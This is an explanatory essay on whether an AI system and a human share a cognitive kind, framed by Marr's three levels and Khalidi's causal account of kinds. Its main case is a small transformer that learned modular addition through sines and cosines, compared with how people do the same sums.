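# Which of Marr's levels decides whether an AI system and a human share a cognitive kind

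## What are Marr's three levels, and what is a cognitive kind?

Marr's levels of analysis are three ways of explaining a system that processes information, such as a brain or a computer program. The first explains what the system computes and why, the second what procedure it uses, and the third what physical parts carry out that procedure. The neuroscientist David Marr set out the levels in his book *Vision* (1982), chiefly to improve the study of sight. Cognitive scientists have used them ever since, and some now apply them to artificial systems. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) use the levels to guide the choice of methods for studying the models that underlie chatbots.

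Marr's levels also bear on whether a person and an AI system share a cognitive capacity. Two people who can add share one, and what psychologists learn about it in one person they can usually apply to the other. An AI system may also answer 12 when asked for 5 plus 7, but whether it has the same capacity seems to depend on how alike the two must be. Giving the same answers may be enough, or the method, or even the material, may have to match as well. This matters because methods do differ. For example, one small neural network learned to add numbers around a clock face using sines and cosines, which is different from how people learn to do it at school.

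### The cash register and the child

Marr's example was a supermarket cash register. The top level, which he called the computational level, concerns what the device does and why. The cash register adds numbers. Addition maps pairs of numbers to single numbers, so (3, 4) goes to 7, and its properties hold regardless of how one writes the numbers or calculates the sum. The order of the numbers makes no difference (commutativity), nor does their grouping (associativity). Adding zero to a number leaves it unchanged, and every number has an inverse that gives zero when the two are added.

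Marr argued that a cash register adds rather than multiplies because addition fits the rules shoppers already have in mind for a proper bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and buying nothing along with an item should cost the same as the item alone. The total should not depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier, or on whether they are sorted into two piles and paid for separately. Buying an item and then returning it should cost nothing overall. These are the rules for zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses. Marr took it as a theorem that they define addition, which is therefore the right thing for a cash register to compute.

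The four rules do not quite define addition, because modular addition obeys them too. Modular addition wraps round at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock (10 plus 5 is 3). To exclude it, a shopkeeper needs another rule, for instance that adding an item with a price always raises the bill. Marr's way of arguing still works, since this rule also comes from what shopping is like. But the need for it shows how much the "why" matters. A till and a clock need different operations because they have different jobs, although the four rules hold for both.

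The middle level, the algorithmic level, specifies a representation for the input and output and an algorithm for getting from one to the other. Thirty-seven, for example, is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each notation makes some information easy to see and the rest harder to see. An Arabic numeral shows at a glance whether a number is a power of ten but not whether it is a power of two, while the reverse is true in binary. The choice of algorithm depends heavily on the notation, as multiplying in Roman numerals shows. Even within one notation there are usually several algorithms, some faster and some more tolerant of small errors in the data. Cash registers mostly use decimal digits and the addition method taught at school, which starts with the rightmost column and carries whenever a column comes to more than nine.

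The lowest level is implementation, which is how the algorithm is physically realised. *Marr's Three Levels* (McClamrock, 1991) mentions that a cash register might hold its digits as positions of a ten-notch metal wheel or as electrical states in a logic circuit. Marr pointed out that a child who adds from right to left and carries a digit may be using the same algorithm as the cash register, in a different physical form. He also gave the example of two programmers who built a machine out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set for children, that ran a standard unbeatable algorithm for tic-tac-toe.

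| Level | Question | Cash register | Child doing sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does it compute, and why that? | Addition, because a proper bill follows the rules of addition | Addition, for whatever reason the child has for doing the sum |
| Algorithmic | With what representations, and by what steps? | Decimal digits, rightmost column first, carrying | The same, if the child uses the school method |
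| Implementation | What physically carries out the steps? | Wheels, or wires and transistors | A nervous system, perhaps with pencil and paper |

Marr regarded the levels as only loosely coupled. Hardware does favour some algorithms over others. A brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, for example, so it suits methods that do many things at once. But an investigator can often settle a question at one level while leaving the others open, as Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio did. In 1976 they published an algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes, but they later concluded, mainly from experiments on human perception, that the brain does not use it. A second algorithm, from 1979, fitted the experiments better. Their theory of what the visual system computes stayed the same throughout. Behavioural experiments could distinguish the two algorithms because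 different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information.

### Kinds and projection

In philosophy, a kind is a class whose members share more than the properties that define the class. Khalidi (2024), in *Natural Kinds*, contrasts dogs and hurricanes with "round and green things", a class that includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. These have little in common beyond being round and green. A cognitive kind is a class of mental states, processes or capacities whose members share enough to support generalisation and explanation. Candidates include belief (a state), learning (a process) and language (a capacity).

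Such classes are wanted because they support projection, the inference that what holds of some members also holds of others. *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks* (Khalidi, 2015) gives a rough definition: predicate P is projectible relative to predicate Q if one can legitimately infer "x is Q" from "x is P" by induction. A chemist can infer from "this is gold" that the substance has a melting point of 1337 K, a density of 19.3 grams per cubic centimetre and many other properties. Hardly anything follows from "this is dirt", since sand, oil and soot can all be dirt. Projectibility holds between pairs of predicates, so a term can be good for one inference and useless for another. For example, one can infer that an emerald is green but not that it is oval. Projectibility also comes in degrees, because some generalisations hold across more circumstances than others and some kinds support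 a greater variety of generalisations.

Suppose psychologists find that children make more mistakes in addition as the number of carries goes up. This finding is some reason to expect the same pattern from an AI system if its adding belongs to the same cognitive kind as the children's, but not if the two share only the word "adding". The everyday word is a poor guide to whether they share a kind. Khalidi reports an argument that "memory" covers several different things and is not a kind, though memory for events and memory for facts may each be one. The same could be true of "adding".

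Khalidi gives a causal explanation of why projection works for gold and not for dirt. Gold's core properties are atomic number 79 and a mass number within a narrow range. When large quantities of atoms with these properties gather under ordinary conditions, they produce gold's colour, lustre, density and melting point. A kind, on this account, is a "node" in a causal network, meaning a property or small group of properties that gives rise to a recurring set of further properties. Correlation is not enough, because someone could correctly infer gold's melting point from its colour, lustre and malleability without having found what causes them to occur together. Khalidi (2023) applies the account to the mind in *Cognitive Kinds*, a chapter of his book *Cognitive Ontology*.

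Khalidi's causal account differs from two better-known views. The philosopher Richard Boyd also took kinds to be clusters of causally connected properties, but the strict version of his view requires some mechanism to keep the cluster in balance. Khalidi drops that requirement, because a shared function or a relation to the surroundings may hold the properties together instead. Essentialists require more than either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* defines an essence as a property or set of properties that is both necessary and sufficient for membership, and many essentialists add that it has to be intrinsic to the thing and lie in its microstructure. That last requirement makes a silicon adder and a human one look like poor candidates for a common kind before anyone has examined them. The causal account leaves the question open, because the core properties of adding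 may or may not be functional, though Khalidi himself places cognition broadly at the computational level.

Being built by people doesn't count against a machine's membership in a cognitive kind. Boyd (1991), in *Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, argued for treating even social kinds like natural kinds where they matter to explanation or induction. Khalidi dislikes the word "natural" here partly because it tempts people to dismiss kinds that include artificial things, such as AI systems.

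### From explaining a system to sorting it

Marr held that understanding a machine completely requires understanding it at all three levels. He did not present the levels as tests of whether two machines are of the same kind, so using them that way needs an argument. The same mechanics explains how an apple and a cat fall, but that does not make apples and cats a kind of much interest to biology. Likewise, one theory of addition may apply to both a cash register and a child without settling whether they share a cognitive capacity. Khalidi acknowledges that he is adding "an ontological dimension" to Marr's account, which was about method and knowledge.

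*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) applies Marr's levels to consciousness, treating each level as a coarser description of the one below. The algorithmic level groups together all physical systems that run the same algorithm, ignoring their physical differences. The computational level groups together all algorithms that compute the same function. The "critical" level for any property is the coarsest description that still keeps every difference relevant to that property. Theories of consciousness disagree about which level is critical. Analytic behaviourists, who think having a mind is a matter of how a system behaves, choose the computational level; computational functionalists, who think it is a matter of information processing, choose the algorithmic level; and biological naturalists, who think living tissue matters, choose the implementation level.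 The framework doesn't settle which theory is right, but it makes the disagreement clear, and one can also ask which level is critical for adding.

There are then three candidate criteria for saying that an AI system and a person share a cognitive kind.

1. Same computation. The two compute the same function, and the function suits their tasks for the same reason. Comparing outputs over a stated range of inputs tests the first half of this. The second half calls for a look at what each system is for.
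2. Same algorithm. The two use the same representations and transform them by the same steps. Errors and timing are evidence here, and so is whatever researchers find by looking inside.
3. Same implementation. The two realise their representations and steps in the same physical way. Since no two brains match in every detail, whoever proposes this criterion has to state how close a match is close enough.

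A match at one of Marr's levels could be necessary for two systems to share a cognitive kind, sufficient, both or neither. One pair of systems that shares the kind without matching is enough to refute the claim that a match is necessary. The claim that it is sufficient fails if a pair matches but does not support the projections one wanted. People who say that a level "decides" usually mean that a match there is both necessary and sufficient, which is a stronger claim than the usual arguments support.

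The criteria are also connected. In the scheme of Chandaria and colleagues, fixing every detail of the implementation fixes the algorithm, and fixing the algorithm fixes the function. So if the same computation is sufficient for sharing a kind, the same algorithm is sufficient too, and if the same algorithm is necessary, so is the same computation. The remaining dispute is over how far down the levels a match must reach to be enough. Chandaria and colleagues describe the computational level by the system's goal and its mapping from inputs to outputs. The nesting holds for the mapping but need not hold for Marr's "why", which depends partly on things outside the device, so two physically identical parts can serve different purposes. In McClamrock's example, the same air valve is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets of a carburettor and a throttle if it sits below them.

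The causal account also complicates the question, because on that account few kinds have a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. Even gold has only one strictly necessary property, its atomic number, and Khalidi notes that any of several mass numbers will then complete the set. Similarly, a capacity such as adding could have one requirement at the computational level and several acceptable algorithms beneath it. If so, no single level would decide whether an AI system and a human share that capacity.

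A human can also match different systems at different levels. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) defends the possibility that a symbolic system, one that manipulates discrete symbols by explicit rules, correctly describes the problem people solve, while something closer to a neural network better describes how they solve it. If so, people match the symbolic system at Marr's computational level and the network at his algorithmic level, and which one shares a cognitive kind with them depends on which level is the criterion.

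Multiple realisation occurs when systems that differ at a lower level share a higher-level kind, as when different neural structures perform the same psychological function. Philosophers distinguish it from multiple realisability, the claim that this could happen even if it never does, and they dispute both. Calling the till and the child an example of multiple realisation assumes that the two share a kind.

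### Where the lines between the levels fall

Other writers have proposed different sets of levels. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on levels of analysis, Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, proposed several tightly integrated levels distinguished by their timescale, functional role and mode of operation. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed semantic, symbolic and biological levels. McClamrock matches these to Marr's, but the top levels correspond only loosely. Pylyshyn's semantic explanations refer to things outside the system's states, such as numbers or somebody's need for help, whereas Marr's top level concerns a function and its fitness for a task.

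McClamrock thinks both men conflated two ways of going down a level. One is breaking a process into smaller steps, and the other is describing a part by its own local properties instead of its role in the whole. The first can happen many times in one machine, as when a program in a high-level language runs on a lower-level one, which runs on logic gates. The number of layers in a given system therefore has to be discovered empirically, and on this reading Marr supplied three kinds of question to ask about each layer. This complicates classification because two systems might run the same algorithm at one layer and different algorithms at the layer beneath, so a claim that they share an algorithm has to state the layer.

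Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, finds a level missing between the algorithm and its physical implementation. An algorithm needs a computational architecture to run on, which is an organised set of components such as a processor and a memory, distinct from both the algorithm and the physical material. Marr and Poggio gave this architecture a separate level in 1976, which they called "mechanisms". Poggio told Piccinini that Marr later left it out to keep the scheme simple, and because researchers who want to know the architecture of a nervous system have to study the one implementation there is.

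A similar difficulty arises with artificial neural networks. A conventional program is text that can be moved from one computer to another, so its algorithm is easy to separate from the hardware. A trained network consists of simple units and numerical weights on the connections between them. Training sets the weights and nobody writes the algorithm down, so researchers have to recover it from the same units and weights that carry it out. Accounts therefore disagree about where to draw the line between algorithm and implementation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science places a network's architecture and learning procedure at the algorithmic level and counts only software and chips as implementation. Ku and colleagues place artificial neurons and circuits (parts of a network that carry out an identifiable computation) at the implementation level, and look for the algorithm mainly in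 behaviour, for instance in systematic errors.

If researchers find different circuits in two networks that both add, this is a difference of implementation under the division that Ku and colleagues use, and the networks may still share an algorithm. Under the encyclopedia's division, the difference lies above the hardware and looks like a difference of algorithm. It is safest to go by Marr's definitions rather than by which part of the machine is being examined. The claim that a network represents a number as an angle is about representation, so it belongs to the algorithmic level even if the evidence comes from individual units. Which units represent the number is a matter of implementation.

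## How does a small network do modular addition, and how do people do it?

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied how neural networks learn by training small ones to add modulo 113. They worked out from one network's weights that it uses sines and cosines to add as if moving around a clock face. This work is an example of mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to recover the computations inside a trained neural network.

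### The experiment

The network is a transformer, the type behind today's chatbots, but it has only one layer. It receives three symbols: a number a, a number b and an equals sign. The numbers run from 0 to 112. Each enters the network as a list of 113 entries, all 0 except for a single 1 whose position identifies the number. This format doesn't show that 56 comes after 55 or that 55 has two digits, so any order among the numbers has to come from training.

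A table of weights called the embedding first turns each label into a list of 128 values. Four attention heads then combine information about a and b at the equals sign, and 512 simple units called neurons transform the result. A last set of weights gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,830 pairs, and kept the rest for testing. They trained it for 40,000 epochs. In each epoch, the network processed all the training pairs, and the training algorithm then adjusted the weights slightly to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability. They also used weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps helping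 to reduce the loss.

The network soon answered every training pair correctly but still failed on the test pairs. After around 10,000 epochs, its test accuracy climbed steeply to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call grokking. The network was now answering thousands of sums that had not appeared in its training, so it could not simply have been recalling stored answers.

### The trigonometric algorithm

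Nanda and colleagues call the method they found in the weights Fourier multiplication. It has four steps and turns adding numbers into adding angles.

1. Turn each number into an angle. The number a becomes the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers from 0 to 112 lie in order round a circle, like the hours on a clock that has 113 of them.
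2. Add the angles, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Score every candidate answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. Do the same at a few other frequencies and add up the scores.

Take 55 + 71, which is 126, or 13 modulo 113. With k = 1, the number 55 is at about 175 degrees, so its cosine and sine are −0.997 and 0.083. The number 71 is at about 226 degrees, with cosine −0.692 and sine −0.722. The first identity gives (−0.997)(−0.692) − (0.083)(−0.722) = 0.750, and the second gives (0.083)(−0.692) + (−0.997)(−0.722) = 0.662. These are the cosine and sine of about 41 degrees, the angle for 13. The two angles add up to 401 degrees, but a full turn of 360 degrees doesn't change a sine or cosine, so no separate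 step is needed to subtract 113.

In the third step, 13 scores exactly 1. Its neighbour 14 is only about three degrees further round the circle and scores 0.998, so the right answer wins by less than 0.002. A network would need very large weights to turn that margin into a confident answer, and weight decay discourages large weights.

Other frequencies solve this problem. Because 113 is prime, every frequency from 1 to 112 puts the numbers at the same 113 points on the circle, in a different order. Each frequency therefore has two wrong answers that score 0.998, but which two depends on the frequency. At k = 14 they are the numbers 8 away from the right answer, since 14 × 8 = 112, one step short of a full turn. Nanda and colleagues point out that at k = 35 a number 8 away scores −0.990, so adding the scores from the two frequencies removes the near-tie.

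The network they studied most closely uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer, 13, scores 5 and the answer 14 scores far lower. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 29 and 110, both 16 away from 13.

| Frequency k | Score of 13 (right) | Score of 14 | Score of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.34 |
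| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5 | about −2.0 | about 2.6 |

The real network does not weight the five equally. Its strongest frequency counts about 1.6 times as much as its weakest.

### Evidence that the network works this way

A network could give the same answers by some other method, so Nanda and colleagues looked for the algorithm at each stage between input and output. They started with the embedding and applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. The embedding had sizeable components at only six of the 56 distinct frequencies (k and 113 − k count as one), and five of those six matter in the rest of the network. Such periodic patterns are unlikely to arise by chance, but they don't show what the network does with them.

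The output weights are more informative. Through them, the output depends on the activity of the 512 neurons almost entirely along ten directions, two for each of the five frequencies. If the algorithm is right, activity along these directions should follow cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), and these functions explain 93% to 98% of the variance in each case. The final scores for all 113 candidates on all 12,769 pairs should then be a weighted sum of five cosines, cos(w(a+b−c)), and this sum explains 95% of their variance.

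The middle step requires multiplying terms such as cos(wa) and cos(wb), and a transformer has no built-in operation for that. Attention comes close, because each head multiplies a weight by information, and both depend on the inputs. In two of the four heads, both factors were mainly waves of the same frequency, so their product contained the necessary terms. The other two heads mostly amplified the waves. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula built from sines and cosines of a single frequency and products of two of them. The network therefore approximates the identities instead of calculating them exactly.

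The strongest evidence comes from ablation, removing or replacing part of a network to see what changes. When the researchers replaced the 433 neurons with their formulas, the loss rose by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly worsening the network's performance. These percentages compare networks that are all nearly perfect, since the original loss was only 0.00000024. But removing the ten directions from the neurons' activity raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers the same probability.

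Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis with other random starting weights, moduli, amounts of data and numbers of layers. Four more networks of the same design used three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones. Every network that they trained with weight decay and that generalised used some version of the algorithm, though the fit varied. In one network trained on 80% of the pairs, the cosines explained only 64% of the variance in the scores. The evidence is strongest for the main network, and researchers dispute how well the description fits other networks trained on this task.

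### Three phases of training

Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network uses, so they could check when in training those frequencies began to matter. They measured the "excluded loss" by removing the five frequencies from the network's scores and seeing how badly it then did on the training pairs. A network that relies on stored answers should do almost as well as before, whereas one that relies on the trigonometric algorithm should fail. They measured the "restricted loss" by keeping only the five frequencies, which shows how well the algorithm would do alone. The two measures divide training into three phases.

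| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Begins to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During memorisation, the network learns the training pairs without using the five frequencies. During circuit formation, its training accuracy stays perfect while it gradually shifts from using stored answers to using trigonometry. The test loss doesn't reflect this change because the stored answers still interfere with the scores on new pairs. Weight decay removes the stored answers in the cleanup phase. Test accuracy therefore jumps at the end, when most of the new method is already in place.

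This network would perform perfectly on its training pairs at both epoch 2,000 and epoch 14,000, but it would mostly be recalling answers at the first point and calculating them at the second. Input-output equivalence over a limited set of inputs can therefore hide a change of algorithm within a single system.

Researchers can compute the two measures only after they have analysed the finished network, so Nanda and colleagues could not have used them to predict when the jump would come. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) found a different kind of evidence for hidden progress in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*. They trained 20 networks with a single hidden layer to add modulo 31. Throughout a stretch of training chosen in advance, every network got all its training pairs right and its training loss varied by less than 8%, yet accuracy on new pairs rose from zero to over 90%. The researchers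 also fitted new output weights to the hidden layer, using only the training pairs. These reached 90% accuracy on new pairs more than 3,000 updates before the networks themselves did, so the hidden layer already held what was needed for new sums before the networks' own output weights could use it. The timing may differ under ordinary training, because Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used an unusual training rule that takes steps of fixed length even when the loss is flat.

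Weight decay seems to drive the change. Nanda and colleagues' networks only memorised without it or some other pressure towards simpler solutions. The amount of data matters too. Networks that saw 60% or more of the pairs generalised straight away, while those that saw 10% or 20% had still not generalised after 40,000 epochs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes an explanation in which two circuits compete, one that memorises and one that generalises. The memorising circuit needs more weight as the number of training pairs grows, but the generalising, trigonometric circuit needs the same amount however many pairs there are, so weight decay comes to favour it. The explanation also predicted new effects, which experiments confirmed. One was "ungrokking", in which a network that had generalised goes back to memorising.

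### Why training produces waves

Three papers from 2026 offer explanations of why training leads a network to add with sines and cosines. All three deal with networks simpler than the transformer.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, start from the training data. If the first number is fixed at x, the correct answer is always the second number moved x places round the circle, so the table matching second numbers to answers is a shift by x. Two shifts give the same result in either order. Because of this, all the shifts share a set of patterns that each shift leaves unchanged apart from a multiplying factor, and for shifts round a circle these patterns are waves. Early in training, if the initial weights are small, these tables largely determine how the weights change. The equations for the weights then separate into one independent set for each frequency.

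For a single neuron, let u, v and z be the strengths of a given frequency in its weights for the first number, the second number and the output. Ignoring the phases of the waves, u changes at a rate of roughly Cvz − λu, where C is a constant and λ is the amount of weight decay. The equations for v and z have the same form. Each strength grows with the product of the other two, so a frequency that starts slightly stronger than the others increases its lead. Weight decay opposes this growth, so a frequency must exceed a threshold to keep growing. If no frequency in a neuron does, the neuron's weights shrink towards zero.

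Wang and colleagues tested weight decay on training sets in which a tenth of the answers were wrong. Without weight decay, the network memorised all the answers, including the wrong ones, and got none of the test pairs right. With a moderate amount, it generalised well and ignored the wrong answers. With twice that amount, it failed to learn at all.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, show in more detail how one frequency comes to dominate each neuron. The dominant frequency is the one whose waves start out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights decide the outcome. It would explain why networks of the same design end up with different frequencies.

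They explain the late jump somewhat differently from Nanda and colleagues, however. In He and colleagues' network, which added modulo 23, the weights were still growing overall when the test loss fell sharply, and weight decay dominated only later. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the weights shrank sharply at the same time as the test loss fell. Weight decay matters in both cases, but it may not cause the jump in quite the same way.

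The third paper is about why the numbers end up on a circle. Theories of how networks sort inputs into classes often predict that the classes spread out as far from each other as possible, which for 97 classes takes 96 dimensions. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, found that a network adding modulo 97 used essentially two. They calculate that spreading out lowers the loss by only a limited amount however many classes there are, while the weight saved by using a circle grows in proportion to the number of classes. With enough weight decay, the circle is therefore the better solution. Their analysis covers only a single circle, so it doesn't explain why the network of Nanda and colleagues used five.

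The three papers attribute the waves to the cyclic structure of the task, combined with training that adjusts weights gradually and penalizes large ones. Someone learning modular arithmetic at school faces the same cyclic structure but learns from instructions and already knows how to add, so there is little reason to expect them to use the same method.

### How people do it

A person who knows modular arithmetic would normally work out 55 + 71 = 126, notice that this is more than the modulus, 113, and subtract 113 to get 13. For a larger total, they would divide by the modulus and keep the remainder. They can do the addition by the school method, with 5 + 1 = 6 in the units column and 5 + 7 = 12 in the tens.

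Psychologists have mostly studied a slightly different form of modular arithmetic, usually to learn how stress affects thinking. In *From Poor Performance to Success Under Stress*, Beilock and DeCaro (2007) asked 92 students to judge statements such as 34 ≡ 18 (mod 4), which is true if 34 and 18 leave the same remainder when divided by 4. The instructions told students to subtract the second number from the first, divide the result by the modulus, and answer "true" if there was no remainder. Here 34 − 18 = 16, which is divisible by 4, so the statement is true. The students solved 24 problems without paper. After 8 of them, they wrote down how they had reached their answer, but they could not predict which 8 these would be.

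Many students described the procedure step by step, though not always in the school order. One "subtracted the numbers in the 10s spot first" and then dealt with the units. Others took shortcuts. For instance, some reasoned that two even numbers have an even difference, and that an even modulus will probably divide it. Beilock and DeCaro calculated that a set of rules like this would answer 66% of the problems correctly. Correct answers took 5.6 seconds on average.

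The choice of method depended partly on working memory, the ability to keep a small amount of information in mind while using it. Without added pressure, students with more working memory reported using the full procedure more often and made fewer mistakes. Beilock and DeCaro put a second group under pressure by offering money for improvement, telling students that a partner's payment also depended on them, and filming them. In that group, students with more working memory were no more accurate than the rest and used the full procedure no more often.

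People's written accounts of their thinking may be tidier than the thinking was, but a second study relies less on such reports. In *Diagnosing and alleviating the impact of performance pressure on mathematical problem solving*, DeCaro, Rotar and colleagues (2010) varied the on-screen layout of the same kind of problem. Earlier research had found that people tend to keep track of a sum written in a row by talking to themselves ("carry the 1"), and of one written in a column by picturing it. Worrying is also a kind of inner speech, so it should interfere mainly with problems written in a row. Pressure did reduce accuracy only on row problems that had two-digit numbers and required borrowing, and it did not affect students who said the steps aloud as they worked. If people had no intermediate results to remember, it would be hard to see why the layout and the borrowing should matter. The experiment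 is a rough human counterpart of an ablation, though worry is much less precise than deleting one frequency from a network.

Neither study used exactly the network's task. The students judged statements instead of producing sums, the moduli in Beilock and DeCaro's problems ran only from 2 to 9, and the experimenters had just taught the students what to do. The results are good evidence that people can do modular arithmetic in steps, using ordinary decimal arithmetic and remembering intermediate results. They are weaker evidence about what people would do without instruction.

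People do not calculate every step either. According to Rickard and Bourne (1996), skilled adults typically retrieve basic facts such as 3 × 6 from memory. Ashcraft and Krause (2007) add that with larger numbers, people more often count or work from a sum they know, which is slower and leads to more mistakes. So a person probably recalls the 5 + 7 in the tens column and calculates the steps around it. DeCaro and colleagues note that with enough practice, people can remember the answer even to a problem with several steps. The network changed in the opposite direction, from storing answers to using a general method.

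### What differs

The two methods reach 13 by routes that have little in common.

| | Network | Person using the taught method |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Each number as five angles, each given by a cosine and a sine | Decimal digits, kept in mind as words or as a picture |
| Steps | Multiply and add waves, then score the candidates | Add digits, carry if necessary, compare with 113, subtract |
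| Order | All five frequencies side by side, and all 113 candidates at once | One column after another, and the subtraction only after the addition |
| Intermediate results | The cosine and sine of w(a+b) at each frequency | The ordinary sum, 126 |
| Wrapping round | Automatic, because a full turn changes nothing | A separate step |
| Final answer | The candidate with the highest score | What remains after subtracting |

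The difference is clearest in the intermediate results. A person reaches 126 before getting 13 and can report doing so. In the trigonometric algorithm, 126 and 13 are the same angle at every frequency, so the angles don't show whether the sum passed 113. The network also has no equivalent of a carry, because it doesn't represent numbers as digits.

The methods also differ in what should make a sum hard. Carrying, borrowing and going past the modulus all give a person more to do and more to remember, while the network performs the same operations for 55 + 71 as for 2 + 3. If a disturbance made the network get 55 + 71 wrong, the most likely wrong answers would be 29 and 110, at least if the five frequencies had equal weights. A person is more likely to be off by one, or by ten after a mistake in the tens column.

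A person could also do the sum without digits, by picturing a dial with 113 marks and turning a pointer 55 places and then another 71. This would be closer to how the network represents numbers, although the person would still be counting marks and not multiplying cosines. Beilock and DeCaro sorted their students' reports into step-by-step calculation and shortcuts based on familiar number patterns, and neither category resembles turning a dial.

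## Why might sameness at the computational level be enough?

The network and the person both get 13 when adding 55 and 71 modulo 113, though the network combines waves and the person carries digits. If two systems need to match only at Marr's computational level to share a cognitive kind, this difference in method doesn't matter. Khalidi offers the strongest support for that view, but his examples are animals and people, so applying his argument to the network takes extra steps.

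### The vervets' alarm calls

Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and monkeys that hear a call take evasive action suited to the predator. In *Cognitive Kinds*, Khalidi uses this example to show what a computational account includes. It covers what the monkeys see or hear and which call they make in response. It also covers why they have calls for these predators, what mistakes they make and how often, how much of the system is innate, and what selection pressures could have produced it. It leaves out how a monkey's brain encodes the sight of an eagle and which nerve cells then produce the call.

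Some patterns of error follow from the task, so a comparison at the computational level can include mistakes, even though they are usually evidence about algorithms. If a monkey can die from missing a leopard but loses only a few minutes to a false alarm, we would expect more false alarms than misses, whatever algorithm the monkey uses.

Khalidi argues that such explanations work because the cognitive domain contains "relatively self-contained causal processes", which people can understand without knowing much about the underlying algorithms and physical structures. "Self-contained" means that investigators know most of the causal inputs and can safely ignore other influences. Here the leopard causes the call and the call causes the escape. This causal chain would still hold if half the troop recognised leopards by their spots and the other half by their way of moving.

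On Khalidi's causal account of kinds, if the cognitive properties that give rise to others are computational, then cognitive kinds are computational kinds. Two systems with the same computational properties would then share a cognitive kind, however much their algorithms differed.

Khalidi points to a similar pattern in biology. The eyes of arthropods, such as insects, have a different structure from those of vertebrates, but both serve sight and show similar psychophysical effects (regular relations between a stimulus and what the animal perceives). He takes this example from the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf, who is also one of his main critics. The example helps his case because the projection holds across a large difference in structure.

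### Function, surroundings and history

Khalidi sorts cognitive systems by function, in two senses of the word. A system's causal-role function is what it now contributes to something larger. Its selected-effect function is what it did in the past that explains why it still exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Khalidi takes a cognitive system's function to be a response to a problem in the organism's surroundings, and sometimes one that natural selection favoured. Surroundings and history therefore help determine a system's kind.

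Khalidi (2023), in *Concepts*, finds psychologists sorting in this way when they study children. He describes an experiment by Greif and colleagues in which children aged three to five asked questions about unfamiliar animals and artefacts. They asked more about what the artefacts were for, and more about where the animals lived. The researchers concluded that the children had the concepts of animal and artefact, though they might not have been able to put the difference into words. Khalidi thinks psychologists credit children with the adult concept partly because children are in contact with the same animals as adults and are joining the same community of speakers. Present abilities also matter, because someone who thinks that apples are brown, starchy and grow underground, and can't tell them from potatoes, would not normally count as having the concept of an apple, even after years of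 contact with them.

Ward, in *The Individuation of Cognitive Kinds*, suspects that Khalidi has confused evidence for a concept with what makes it that concept. A rumbling stomach is evidence of hunger, but nobody is hungry because of the rumbling. Likewise, the fact that a child will soon understand animals as adults do may only be evidence that the child has some version of the concept now. Khalidi replied that the child and the adult have the same concept even though what goes on in their heads differs a lot, and that their shared surroundings are part of what makes it the same. Ward answered that a purely internal kind could also allow for many internal differences, which seems right, since the child and the adult might share some broad inner feature. The exchange still helps the case for the computational level, because neither side requires the child and the adult to think about animals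 by the same steps.

### What this implies for the adding network

Suppose the network and a person compute the same function when they add modulo 113. On Khalidi's view, the network's sines and cosines and the person's digits and carries then both lie below the cognitive domain. They are two ways of exercising the same capacity, just as one could recognise a leopard by its spots or by its movement.

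The two must also match in function in Khalidi's sense. The network has no ancestors, so natural selection can't have given it a function. But *Cognitive Kinds* mentions Garson's broader version of the selected-effect account, on which a trait can also gain a function by being retained when other traits are not. Khalidi notes that this covers trial-and-error learning. The network's training fits this account fairly well, because under weight decay the only weights that stayed large were those that kept helping to produce correct sums. Producing correct sums is therefore arguably the function of the trigonometric circuit. It is also the function of a pupil's column method, if the pupil kept using the method because it gave the right answers.

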